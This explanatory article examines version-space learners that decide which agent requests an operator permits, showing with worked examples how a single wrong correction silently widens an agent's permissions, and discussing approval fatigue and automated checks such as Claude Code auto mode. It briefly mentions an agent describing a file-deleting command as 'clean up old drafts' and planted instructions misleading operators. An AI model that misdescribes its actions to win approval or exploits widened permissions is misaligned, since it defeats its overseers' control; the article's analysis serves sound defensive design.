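# How one wrong operator correction can remove the true rule from a version-space permission learner

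## How a version-space learner decides what an agent may do

An AI agent sends requests to read files, change database records or send messages. A permission learner is a program that determines which of these requests the agent may carry out alone. It learns from an operator, who approves or denies the agent's requests, and it records each decision as a correction. The operator has time to judge only a small share of all possible requests, so the learner has to generalise from her corrections to requests she has never seen. If the corrections don't settle whether a request is allowed, the agent asks her or refuses to act.

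Version-space learning, which Mitchell presented in *Version Spaces* (1977), is a method for learning general rules from yes-and-no examples. Mitchell also discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. The method keeps every rule that fits the examples, whereas many learning methods look for just one. This is useful for a permission learner because it can compare the verdicts of all these rules on a new request and let the agent act alone only if the verdicts are the same.

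### Candidate rules and the version space

A permission rule is a function that assigns "permit" or "deny" to every possible request. The true rule is the one the operator would apply if she never made a mistake. The learner does not know the true rule, so it starts from a hypothesis class, a set of candidate rules that its designer fixes in advance.

For example, an agent might work on a company's database, where each request has three attributes: the operation (read or write), the system (test or live) and the amount (one record or many). There are eight possible requests. For each attribute, a candidate rule either requires a particular value or accepts any value, which is written as a question mark. So ⟨read, ?, one⟩ permits the agent to read one record at a time on either system and denies everything else. Each attribute has three options, which gives 27 such rules, and the rule that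 denies every request makes 28. The true rule in this example is ⟨?, test, ?⟩, which permits every request on the test system and no others.

A rule is consistent with the corrections if it gives the operator's own answer on every request that she has judged. The version space is the set of all consistent rules in the class. In symbols, with H for the class and (x, y) for a correction that gives answer y to request x:

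V = { h in H : h(x) = y for every correction (x, y) }

The simplest way to compute this set is to list all the rules and delete each one as soon as it conflicts with a correction. The name "exact elimination" refers to the fact that deletion is final. Mitchell, in the lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning*, calls the procedure List-Then-Eliminate. It works well for 28 rules, but with twenty two-valued attributes instead of three, the same kind of class has about 3.5 billion rules, which is too many to list in practice.

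### What an approval and a denial do

Candidate elimination, Mitchell's algorithm, avoids the list by ordering the rules. One rule is more general than another, or equal to it, if it permits every request that the other permits. For permissions, "more general" means "more permissive". The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* stresses that this order depends only on the rules themselves and not on which of them is true. The order is only partial, because some rules can't be ranked against each other. For example, ⟨read, ?, ?⟩ and ⟨?, test, ?⟩ overlap, but each permits something that the other denies, so neither is more general.

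Because of this order, the learner can store only the boundaries of the version space. The most specific boundary, S, holds the consistent rules that permit least, and the most general boundary, G, holds those that permit most. A rule is consistent exactly when it lies between a member of S and a member of G. At the start, S contains only the rule that denies everything, and G contains only the rule that permits everything.

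After an approval, the learner removes from G any rule that denies the approved request. It then replaces each member of S that denies the request with the smallest generalisations that permit it, keeping only those that are at least as specific as some member of G. Finally, it drops any member of S that is more general than another.

A denial works the opposite way and makes G more specific. The learner removes from S any rule that permits the denied request. It replaces each rule in G that permits the request with that rule's smallest specialisations that deny it, keeping only those at least as general as some member of S. It then drops any rule in G that is less general than another member of G.

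Here are four corrections to the database agent, all of them right.

| Correction | S | G | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | deny everything | ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ | 28 |
| Approve: read, test, one | ⟨read, test, one⟩ | ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ | 8 |
| Approve: read, test, many | ⟨read, test, ?⟩ | ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ | 4 |
| Approve: write, test, one | ⟨?, test, ?⟩ | ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ | 2 |
| Deny: read, live, one | ⟨?, test, ?⟩ | ⟨?, test, ?⟩ | 1 |

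The denial in the last row shows how the boundaries constrain each other. Three minimal changes to ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ would make it deny reading one record on the live system: requiring a write, the test system, or many records. ⟨write, ?, ?⟩ and ⟨?, ?, many⟩ both deny reading one record on the test system, which the operator has approved. Only ⟨?, test, ?⟩ is at least as general as S, so only it enters G. The boundaries now coincide, leaving only the true rule.

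G can be larger than this. If the operator had approved only the first request and then denied writing one record on the live system, G would have contained both ⟨read, ?, ?⟩ and ⟨?, test, ?⟩, because her answers would fit either a ban on writing or a ban on the live system. S never holds more than one rule in a class of this kind. The learner finds that rule by comparing the approved requests attribute by attribute and putting a question mark wherever they differ.

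### The unanimity rule and its guarantee

Under the learner's unanimity rule, the agent acts without asking only if every candidate remaining in the version space permits the request. Otherwise it asks or refuses.

The learner can apply this rule without checking every candidate. Each surviving rule is at least as general as some member of S, so if every member of S permits a request, all survivors do. For conjunctive rules like those of the database agent, the learner only needs to check the request against one rule. Similarly, if every member of G denies a request, all survivors do, and the learner can refuse it without asking the operator.

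After the three approvals in the table, the rules ⟨?, test, ?⟩ and ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ remain. Both permit writing many records on the test system, so the agent may now do this without asking, even though the operator has never judged that request. Only the second rule permits reading one record from the live system, so the agent has to ask the operator, and her answer is the fourth correction.

Mitchell's slides show the same three-way behaviour in an example about the weather in which someone enjoys a water sport. Six rules remain after four examples. All six give "yes" for one new day and "no" for another, but they split three against three on a third. When the rules split like this, the learner returns "don't know".

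The guarantee is that the agent never acts alone on a request that the true rule denies. The proof takes three steps.

1. Before the first correction the version space is the whole class, and the true rule is in the class. *This step assumes that the problem is realizable, which means exactly that the class contains the true rule.*
2. The learner deletes a rule only when the rule disagrees with a correction. Every correction is the true rule's own answer, so the true rule never disagrees and the learner never deletes it. *This step assumes that every correction is right.*
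3. The true rule is therefore among the survivors after any number of corrections. If all survivors permit a request, the true rule permits it.

This argument doesn't rely on probability or a minimum number of corrections, so it holds after a single correction and even if the kinds of requests the agent makes change from week to week. But it doesn't guarantee how often the agent will get to act, since a learner that always asked would also satisfy it.

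Step 2 fails as soon as the operator gives one wrong answer. Step 1 can easily fail even if she makes no mistakes. For example, she might sensibly let the agent read anything anywhere but write only on the test system. None of the 28 rules expresses this policy, because each rule can only require individual attributes to have fixed values. Step 1 also fails if her decisions depend on something the request does not record, such as the time of day.

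A learner that admits every possible rule is sure to include the true one, but it cannot generalise. Eight requests allow 2⁸ = 256 rules. After four corrections 16 rules survive, and on each of the four requests that the operator has not judged, eight of them permit and eight deny. The agent would have to ask about every request once. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that no learning takes place without some restriction or preference among rules. The restriction to simple rules lets the learner go beyond the cases that the operator has judged, but it relies on the assumption, which may be wrong, that she decides by a simple rule.

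### Where the guarantee comes from

Rivest and Sloan (1988) define this kind of guarantee in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. They call a learner reliable if the program it produces answers "Yes" or "No" only when that answer is correct, and otherwise returns "I don't know". A program that always returns "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with high probability its program abstains on only a small fraction of cases.

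Their own learner builds a complicated concept from simpler ones that a teacher explains one at a time. Their example is the definition of a dependent in American tax law, which has separate tests for support, income, age and family relation. For each part, the learner keeps a list of all formulas that still fit, and it trusts a value only when every formula on the list gives that value. The shared value must be right because the true formula is on the list, which is step 3 of the proof above. When the learner abstains, it can show which part of the concept caused it to abstain and ask for more examples of that part alone. A permission learner could use this to ask its operator better questions.

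El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that no learner guaranteed to make no errors can have higher coverage than the unanimity rule, which they call the consistent selective strategy. Coverage is the probability that the learner gives a verdict on a new request instead of abstaining, so it determines how much the agent may do without asking. Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* that where two surviving rules disagree, either may be the true one, so no method can be sure of its verdict there. A designer who wants the agent to ask less often must therefore collect more corrections, choose a narrower class of rules, or give up certainty.

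El-Yaniv and Wiener also bound the coverage from below. If the class is finite and the requests come independently from one fixed distribution, then after m labelled requests, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) · ( ln 2 · min{number of rules, number of possible requests} + ln(1/δ) )

For the database agent, the minimum is 8, the number of requests. With m = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 91%. The operator does not have to answer 100 questions to get this bound. If all survivors already agree on a request, a correct answer would delete none of them, so the learner can skip the question and still count the request towards m.

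The bound deteriorates quickly as the class grows. With twenty two-valued attributes, the minimum is about a million, and the formula guarantees 90% coverage only after about 7.3 million requests. For a learner that must always answer and may sometimes be wrong, the corresponding term grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, which is about 22 here. The gap comes from requiring certainty in the worst case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a class for which their bound is tight up to constant factors. Coverage can be even worse for infinite classes. For rules that divide a plane of numerical attributes with a straight line, they give a distribution on which the unanimity rule has zero coverage, however many examples the learner sees. The safety guarantee still holds in that case, but the agent never acts alone.

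Coverage, unlike safety, depends on the distribution of requests. The formula holds only if that distribution stays fixed, so an agent that spends its first month on test data and then moves to customer records may suddenly have to ask much more often than the formula suggests. It still will not exceed its permissions as long as both assumptions of the proof hold.

In this literature, the work most similar to permission learning comes from automated planning, where a program needs to know in which situations an action will work. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) keep a version space of possible preconditions for each action. A precondition is a set of facts that must hold before the action can take place. Successful executions correspond to approvals and failed attempts to denials. The most cautious precondition is easy to compute because it consists of all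 the facts that were true every time the action succeeded. Aineto and Scala prove that a planning model built from the cautious boundaries of these version spaces never allows a step that the true model forbids, and that no other model with this property allows more. The result carries over to permissions almost unchanged, but a permission learner has to rely on the operator's labels, whereas a planning learner observes whether each action worked.

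None of this shows that candidate elimination has been used in agent products. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* names two applications, learning regularities in chemical mass spectroscopy and learning control rules for heuristic search. A builder who uses exact elimination for permissions is relying more on its provable guarantee than on experience. The same chapter attributes the small number of practical applications to the algorithm's poor performance when some training examples are wrong.

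## What one wrong correction does, step by step

The safety proof for the unanimity rule assumes that every correction is right. Exact elimination deletes every rule that conflicts with a correction, and the true rule conflicts with any wrong correction. The first wrong correction, whether an approval or a denial, therefore always deletes the true rule, no matter how many right corrections came before it.

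The true rule can't come back, because later corrections only delete more rules. Every remaining rule also repeats the operator's mistake on the request she misjudged, since the learner has deleted all the rules that don't. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* warns that "just one misclassified example can throw off the whole system".

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, trace this fragility to deleting a rule after a single disagreement. Deleting rules this way is safe if some rule in the class agrees with every answer the teacher would give. Otherwise, they argue, a learner has to be more conservative or it may delete the best rule.

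### How long the true rule survives

Let η be the error rate, the probability that a given correction is wrong, and suppose that errors are independent of one another. The true rule survives one correction with probability 1 − η, so for n corrections

P(the true rule survives) = (1 − η)ⁿ

| Error rate | 10 corrections | 50 corrections | 100 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
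| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

At an error rate of 1%, the learner is more likely than not to have removed the true rule after 69 corrections. At 5%, this takes 14 corrections. For the true rule to remain through 100 corrections with 95% probability, the operator's error rate could be no higher than about one mistake in 2,000 answers.

These odds depend only on the operator's accuracy and the number of corrections, not on the number of candidate rules, so a designer can't improve them by choosing a different class of rules. More corrections usually let the agent act alone more often, but each one is another chance to lose the true rule.

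A learner that asks only when its candidates disagree keeps n small, because it never asks about the same request twice, but it also tends to ask harder questions. As Balcan and colleagues observed in the same 2006 paper, most strategies for choosing informative questions are "noise seeking" on many natural problems, because the most informative examples lie near the border between the two answers, where labels are least reliable. The η in the formula is the error rate on the questions the learner asks, so a rate measured on randomly chosen requests may be too low.

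Independence is also a strong assumption. A tired operator may make all her mistakes in one bad hour, and for the same average error rate, such clustering makes a log more likely to contain no mistakes. However the errors depend on each other, the survival probability is at least 1 − nη. For 20 corrections at an error rate of 1%, this bound is 80%, close to the formula's 82%. For 100 corrections, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

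### One wrong approval in a log of four

The formula gives the chance of losing the true rule, but not what the agent does afterwards. An example can show this. An agent works with a company's files, and its requests have three attributes: the operation (read or write), the environment (sandbox or production) and the data (public or private). Production is the system the company's customers use, and the sandbox is an isolated copy for trying things out.

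The 28 candidate rules have the same form as the database agent's. Every rule except the one that denies everything is a conjunction, meaning it joins its requirements with "and". The true rule is ⟨?, sandbox, ?⟩, or "sandbox only". The operator makes four corrections, and the third is wrong.

| Correction | S | G | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve: read, sandbox, public | ⟨read, sandbox, public⟩ | ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ | 8 |
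| 2. Deny: write, production, private | ⟨read, sandbox, public⟩ | ⟨read, ?, ?⟩, ⟨?, sandbox, ?⟩, ⟨?, ?, public⟩ | 7 |
| 3. Approve, wrongly: read, production, public | ⟨read, ?, public⟩ | ⟨read, ?, ?⟩, ⟨?, ?, public⟩ | 3 |
| 4. Approve: write, sandbox, public | ⟨?, ?, public⟩ | ⟨?, ?, public⟩ | 1 |

After two corrections, seven rules remain, and the true rule is one of the three in G. The agent then asks to read public data in production. Three of the seven rules permit this and four deny it, so the learner has to ask the operator. She sees "read" and "public", overlooks "production", and approves. The learner deletes the four rules that deny the request, including the true rule.

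At this point the damage is still small. S contains only ⟨read, ?, public⟩, so the only thing the agent may do on its own is read public data, either in the sandbox or in production. The operator has approved both herself.

The fourth correction is right, but it makes matters worse. The approved requests now differ in both action (read or write) and environment (sandbox or production), so the learner drops those two requirements and keeps only "public". The agent may now write public data in production, although the operator never approved a write to production.

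The last remaining rule, "anything public", gives the wrong verdict on four of the eight possible requests. It permits reading and writing public data in production, which the true rule denies. It also denies reading and writing private data in the sandbox, which the true rule permits.

If the operator had denied the third request, the counts would have been 8, 7, 4 and 2, leaving the rules ⟨?, sandbox, public⟩ and ⟨?, sandbox, ?⟩. Both require the sandbox, so the agent would never have acted in production. It would still have had to ask about private data in the sandbox, and one correct answer would have settled it.

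The damage depends on which requirements the wrongly approved request breaks. A conjunctive learner keeps a requirement only while every approved request meets it. The true rule here has one requirement, the sandbox, so a single approval in production removes it. If the true rule had been ⟨read, sandbox, ?⟩, the same mistake could have widened the agent's permissions to ⟨read, ?, ?⟩ at most, and the ban on writing would have remained.

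### Why the failure is silent

The rule "anything public" agrees with all four corrections. A colleague who checks the log sees three approvals of public data and one denial of private data, which looks like a sensible policy. Reordering the corrections would not help her, because the same rules fit them in any order.

Nothing in the learner's behaviour shows that a correction was wrong. With only one rule left, every verdict is unanimous, so the agent never asks the operator again. Its coverage is eight requests out of eight, compared with six out of eight at the same stage if the third correction had been right. Judging the two learners by how rarely they ask the operator would therefore favour the one that has lost the true rule.

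A correct answer from the operator on any of the four misjudged requests would contradict the remaining rule, but the learner doesn't ask about them. The agent carries out the two production requests and refuses the two sandbox requests. People may complain about the refusals because they block legitimate work, but they are less likely to complain about the unauthorised production writes, which don't immediately block anyone.

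If a learner asks only when its candidates disagree, the answers to its questions can never empty the version space, however many of them are wrong. When it asks about a request, at least one candidate permits the request and at least one denies it, so at least one agrees with the operator's answer and remains. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026), a theoretical paper on learners that may decline to answer, calls a labelled example realizable in a version space if some remaining rule gives that label. Under this definition, every mistake the operator makes in reply to a question is realizable when she makes it.

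A learner is better off if it also receives corrections it didn't ask for. Suppose someone picks from the eight requests at random, with equal probability, and the operator judges each one correctly. "Anything public" gets half of the requests wrong, so it would take two checks on average to contradict the rule. The learner would then reach collapse, where no candidate fits all the corrections, and the designer would at least know that something is wrong.

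After one wrong correction, right answers to the learner's own questions often lead it to a wrong rule instead of exposing the mistake. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this brittleness with binary search for a threshold. A threshold could be a limit on how much money an agent may spend per purchase. Suppose the limit is a whole number of euros from 0 to 1,023, and the true limit is 400. The learner first asks about a purchase of 512 euros, and the operator wrongly approves it. Only limits of 512 or more remain. The learner then asks about 768, 640, 576 and so on, halving the remaining limits each time, and the operator rightly denies each purchase. After nine right denials, the learner has settled on a limit of 512. A question about a purchase below 512 euros would have been needed to reveal the mistake, but every remaining rule permits such purchases, so the learner never asks about one.

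In practice, an agent can't always choose such convenient questions, because it has to wait for suitable requests to come up. This slows the search, but a mistaken approval of 512 euros still rules out every lower limit.

Some versions of the algorithm make matters worse by stopping when S and G agree. In course notes from the University of Regina, the learner outputs its answer and halts when S and G each contain one rule and the two rules are identical. In the log above, this happens after the fourth correction, so the learner would settle on the wrong rule and accept no more corrections. The learner in the notes also reports inconsistent training data if S and G each contain one rule but the rules differ, even though this only means that learning isn't finished. If the third correction is right, S is ⟨read, sandbox, public⟩ and G is ⟨?, sandbox, ?⟩ after three corrections. The learner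 would therefore report an inconsistency in the error-free log, but accept the log with the mistake.

Asking less over time is also an explicit aim in current work on agent permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes an authorisation mechanism for agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and external software. The mechanism returns ALLOW, DENY or ASK for each call, and is meant to learn from user feedback so that it asks less often about repetitive or similar tasks. Its safety goal is never to allow a call that the current policy does not cover, which protects the user only as far as the policy is right. If a mistaken approval has widened the policy to include writes to production, the mechanism can allow such a write and still meet the goal. A builder who treats fewer questions as progress should therefore check separately that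 the policy is still correct.

### False approvals and false denials

The mistake in the log was a false approval, an approval of a request that the true rule denies. The operator can also make a false denial, a denial of a request that the true rule permits. Both delete the true rule, but their effects on safety can be very different. The next table shows the result of each possible single mistake on the same four requests. In each case, the learner asks only when its candidates disagree.

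| Wrong correction | Rules left after each correction | What the agent may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 7, 4, 2 | Read and write public data in the sandbox |
| False denial: read, sandbox, public | 20, 13, 10, 3 | Write public data in the sandbox |
| False approval: write, production, private | 8, 1 | Everything |
| False approval: read, production, public | 8, 7, 3, 1 | Read and write public data anywhere |
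| False denial: write, sandbox, public | 8, 7, 4, 2 | Read public data in the sandbox |

Wrongly approving a write of private data in production has the worst result. This request differs from the first approved request in all three attributes, so the learner drops all three requirements. After two corrections, the only remaining rule is ⟨?, ?, ?⟩, which allows the agent to do anything without asking.

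Neither false denial lets the agent do anything that the true rule forbids, but a false denial can be just as hard to notice. If the operator wrongly denies writing public data in the sandbox, the counts are 8, 7, 4 and 2, the same as in the log without errors. The next question would be about reading private data in the sandbox. If she rightly approves it, only ⟨read, sandbox, ?⟩ remains, and the questions stop. The agent then refuses every write in the sandbox, although the true rule permits them all.

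The asymmetry arises because the hypothesis class is intersection-closed, which means that for any group of its rules, it also contains the rule that permits exactly the requests they all permit. For example, ⟨read, ?, ?⟩ and ⟨?, sandbox, ?⟩ both permit only reads in the sandbox, and the class also contains the rule for those requests, ⟨read, sandbox, ?⟩. The rules ⟨read, ?, ?⟩ and ⟨write, ?, ?⟩ permit no request in common, so the class must also contain the rule that denies everything.

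*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) lists conjunctions among the intersection-closed classes, along with axis-aligned rectangles and rules that accept at most a fixed number of cases. As a permission rule, a rectangle could limit an agent to purchases below 500 euros between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. A rule that accepts a fixed number of cases is an allowlist with a maximum length.

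In an intersection-closed class, the approvals alone determine which requests all remaining rules permit, as long as at least one rule remains.

1. Let C be the set of requests that every rule fitting the approvals permits. Because the class is intersection-closed, it contains a rule that permits exactly C.
2. Take any rule that fits the whole log. It fits the approvals, so it permits everything in C. It also denies every request that the operator denied, so C contains none of those requests.
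3. The rule that permits exactly C therefore fits both the approvals and the denials, and the learner has not deleted it. All remaining rules permit C, and this one permits nothing else, so the agent may do exactly C alone.

In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) call the closure of the positive examples C. For the permission learner, the positive examples are the approved requests and the target is the true rule. The paper notes that C always lies inside the target, because the target is one of the rules that fit the examples. This requires the approvals to be correct but does not depend on the denials. The older Closure algorithm returns C as its answer, and *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) explains that negative examples do not affect the rule it returns. Similarly, Williams's lecture slides *Version Space Learning* (2007) state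 that a negative example leaves S unchanged when the possible rules are conjunctions together with the rule that accepts nothing.

A false denial can still reduce what the agent learns to do, because it stops the learner from asking questions that the operator would have approved. If the log also contains corrections that the learner didn't ask for, a false denial can eliminate every remaining rule. The unanimity rule's condition is then trivially true, just as `all([])` returns `True` in Python. A direct implementation would therefore permit everything, so the code must first test for an empty version space and refuse if it finds one.

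For an intersection-closed class, the survival formula therefore understates the probability that the agent stays safe. The agent's permissions stay within the true rule as long as the operator makes no false approvals, which are possible only on requests that the true rule denies. If m of her corrections concern such requests and she wrongly approves each independently with probability α, the probability of no false approvals is (1 − α)ᵐ. With 100 corrections, 40 of them about forbidden requests, and α = 1%, this is 67%. If she also makes false denials at the same rate, the probability that the true rule survives all 100 corrections is 37%.

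This protection fails for other classes. Suppose the only candidates are "anything in the sandbox", which is the true rule, and "any read". The operator approves reading in the sandbox, which fits both. She then wrongly denies writing in the sandbox. The learner deletes "anything in the sandbox" and keeps "any read", so her overly cautious denial lets the agent read production data without asking, even though she never approved that access.

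The class lacks the rule "read in the sandbox". With that rule added, the false denial would leave two candidates, "any read" and "read in the sandbox". Only "any read" permits reading in production, so the agent would have to ask. A designer worried about false denials can therefore add the missing intersections to the class.

Alternatively, the learner can ignore denials when it decides what the agent may do alone, and let the agent act only if every rule that fits the approvals permits the request. This is safe against false denials in any rule class that contains the true rule, but it makes the agent ask more often. In the two-rule example, if the operator correctly denies reading in production, exact elimination leaves only "anything in the sandbox", and the agent can write there at once. If the learner ignores that denial, "any read" remains a candidate, and the agent has to ask before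 its first write.

In larger classes, approvals alone may not be enough to learn the rule. Ben-David and colleagues restate a result that a class can be learned from positive examples alone only if the class of all finite intersections of its rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that a class can label in every possible way. Straight-line rules in a plane have a small VC dimension, but their intersections include all convex polygons, which can pick out any subset of points on a circle, however many points there are. The class of intersections therefore has an infinite VC dimension, so no number of approvals is sure to be enough to learn a straight-line rule.

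Ignoring denials also discards information about false approvals. If the operator denies a request that lies in C, then the denial is wrong, one of the approvals is wrong, or the true rule was never in the class. A learner that bases its permissions only on approvals should therefore still store the denials and compare them with C.

### What remains of the guarantee

After a wrong correction, there is no longer a guarantee that the agent never acts alone on a request that the true rule denies. The class contained the true rule at the start, but the learner has deleted it, so the remaining rules can all agree on a verdict that the true rule contradicts. Automatic refusals are no longer justified for the same reason. The coverage bound of El-Yaniv and Wiener also assumes correct labels, and even if the bound still held, high coverage would be of little use when the verdicts may be wrong.

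*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) shows how much depends on keeping the true rule. Its learner predicts only where all remaining rules agree, so it makes no wrong predictions if the true rule stays in the version space in every round. With noisy labels, the analysis needs a separate argument that the true rule stays, and that argument holds only with high probability. Theory for the realizable case avoids this problem by assuming that every label comes from a true rule inside the class, as *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* does.

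Some weaker assurances remain after a wrong correction. Everything the agent did before the first wrong correction was within its permissions, because the true rule was still among the candidates. Once the mistake is known, an audit can therefore start at that correction. The agent also continues to respect every recorded denial while at least one rule remains, since all remaining rules agree with the log. In the example, it will never write private data in production, but it will keep reading public data there because the log contains the operator's approval.

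If the class is intersection-closed and every mistake was a false denial, the safety guarantee still fully holds, as long as the agent refuses to act when no rules remain. The operator can rely on this only if she knows that none of her approvals was wrong, which she can't determine from the log.

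## How often operators err, and what current agent systems assume

A log of corrections doesn't show which ones are wrong, so a designer needs other evidence of how often the operator errs. The error rate affects the choice of learner, because exact elimination is likely to lose the true rule unless errors are very rare. For a learner that tolerates mistakes, the designer still needs an estimate to set the error budget k, the largest number of wrong corrections the learner can withstand.

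### Slips, misunderstandings, misleading requests and changes of mind

The error rate η averages over mistakes that call for different remedies. The simplest is a slip. The operator knows that the file agent should stay in the sandbox, but she overlooks the word "production" in a request and approves it. She would probably deny the same request if she saw it again.

An operator with a persistent misunderstanding judges the same request wrongly every time. If she believes that the agent's access to production is only a simulation, she approves everything. All her answers then fit ⟨?, ?, ?⟩, the rule that permits everything, so her later corrections will never contradict it. A narrower misunderstanding can be easier to notice. If her only mistake is believing that reading public production files is harmless, none of the 28 candidate rules matches her policy. Once she has judged all eight possible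 requests, no candidate will fit her answers, and the designer will know that something is wrong.

When requests are chosen at random, a misunderstanding that affects 5% of them removes the true rule as quickly as slips at a rate of 5%. The designer can find many slips by asking the operator again, but the operator will confidently repeat a misunderstanding. A colleague who doesn't share the misunderstanding may catch it.

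A misleading request can cause an error even if the operator is careful and understands her own policy. An agent might describe a command that deletes customer files as "clean up old drafts". A colleague who reads the same description will probably approve the command too, so a second opinion helps only if he can see what the command does. The rate of such errors depends on the agent as well as the operator, so it can rise suddenly when the agent is updated or when an attacker plants instructions in a file the agent reads.

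The safety proof also fails when the operator changes her mind, because it assumes that the true rule stays the same. If she denies all production access in May and allows public reads there in June, both answers are right when she gives them, but no single rule fits both. The designer should record when the new policy starts and stop using older corrections that it overturns. Counting those corrections as mistakes would make the operator look careless.

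### What people allow their agents to share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how people decide which personal data an AI agent may share. They recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and removed two for invalid responses. Each participant imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 permission questions from a pool of 65, which covered eight domains such as travel, finance and entertainment. For each piece of data, the participant could choose to always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once, or never share it. In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not require.

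Many participants gave the same answer throughout a domain. About 85% allowed everything or denied everything in entertainment, and a similar share did so for smart-home devices, but only 32% to 44% did in shopping, finance and travel. For 46.3% of participants, permission rates across domains had a standard deviation below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues describe as mostly consistent.

Among pairs of participants who answered the same questions, 69.7% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. Participants agreed most about harmless data such as music listening history. They split almost evenly on account credentials, where the standard deviation was 0.498 and the maximum for a yes-or-no answer is 0.5. A designer who pools corrections from several operators should therefore expect them to disagree about policy on sensitive requests, and these disagreements can look like errors.

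The study measured how much a person's answers varied within a domain, but it did not show anyone the same request twice, so these figures are not error rates. Someone who allows everything in a domain is perfectly consistent by this measure, whether she thought about each request or just clicked through them all.

The results on unnecessary data come closer to measuring mistakes. Participants shared these data 78.2% of the time when they believed the data were necessary, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that the data were unnecessary. This suggests that a plausible but false reason for a request can greatly increase false approvals. But Wu and colleagues defined "necessary" by what each tool needs to do its job, which is not the same as a person's true rule. A person may reasonably withhold her passport number even if the agent then can't book her flight.

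### Why a predictor's disagreements are not operator errors

Wu and colleagues also built a system that predicts people's permission decisions. It combines a language model, which reads a user's earlier decisions and some facts about that user, with collaborative filtering, which uses the decisions of similar users. They tested it on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, using only the answers "always share" and "never share".

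| What the predictor uses | Requests it decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No permission history | all | 66.9% |
| History from 1–4 queries | all | 77.7% |
| Full history | all | 85.1% |
| Full history, high-confidence predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

Participants chose "always share" in 69.3% of these decisions, so a program that always predicted sharing would have been more accurate than the predictor without history. But it would have shared everything that people wanted to withhold, while the predictor shared about 31% of it without history and about 15% with the full history. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to safety. Reaching 94.4% also means leaving almost three quarters of the decisions to the user.

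It is tempting to treat the remaining 14.9% of disagreements as an estimate of η. But a disagreement only shows that the predictor and the person gave different answers, and either may be wrong. If e is the predictor's own error rate, measured against the true rule, and the two err independently, then

disagreement rate = η(1 − e) + e(1 − η)

A disagreement rate of 14.9% could mean that only the predictor erred, that only the people erred, or that both erred about 8% of the time. A predictor does worst on people with varied preferences, who may be making finer distinctions rather than mistakes. For one participant whose decisions varied widely between domains, the predictor matched the decisions only 49% of the time.

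The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the predictor learns from the same people's decisions and can learn their mistakes. A user who approves everything without reading is perfectly predictable, so close agreement with a predictor doesn't show that an operator is reliable.

### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives 97%.

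Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with automated checks. Anthropic introduced it as a research preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It became the default for several paid plans on 14 August, a change reported shortly beforehand in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026).

A high approval rate shows inattention only if someone has counted the wrong approvals. Anthropic itself notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Let q be the share of requests that the true rule denies, α the probability that the operator wrongly approves one of these, and β the probability that she wrongly denies a permitted one. Then

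approval rate = (1 − q)(1 − β) + qα

If q, the share of requests that should be denied, is 3%, an operator who never errs approves 97% of requests. An operator who reads nothing and denies 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but errs on about 5.8% of them, so we can't tell the two operators apart by their approval rates.

Hyrax, a website for software developers, reports a test that counted wrong approvals. Human testers reviewed 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143, or 13.6%. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

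These testers may have been less careful than people whose own files are at risk, or more careful because they expected a test, so the figures may not apply to everyday work. The figures still show why an overall error rate can mislead. Suppose 1% of the requests an operator reviews are dangerous, and she approves 86% of those, as the testers did, but makes no other mistakes. Her overall error rate is then below 0.9%. In an intersection-closed class, only false approvals can widen the agent's permissions beyond the true rule, so the designer needs an estimate of α as well as η.

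The decline within a session also means errors aren't spread evenly over the log. A short trial with a fresh operator would underestimate the error rate of one who answers prompts all day.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. This may be right, but users who read both equally carefully might still reject plans more often, because a plan can be unsatisfactory for many reasons unrelated to safety.

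Anthropic, assessing its own product, says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. A designer could train a permission learner on an automated checker's verdicts instead of a person's. The checker wouldn't get tired, but it may misjudge similar commands in the same way each time. Asking again wouldn't expose such mistakes, just as it doesn't expose a person's persistent misunderstandings.

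### What recent systems assume about their feedback

Several recent systems learn safety rules for agents from examples or feedback. They also depend on correct examples, although they don't use exact elimination.

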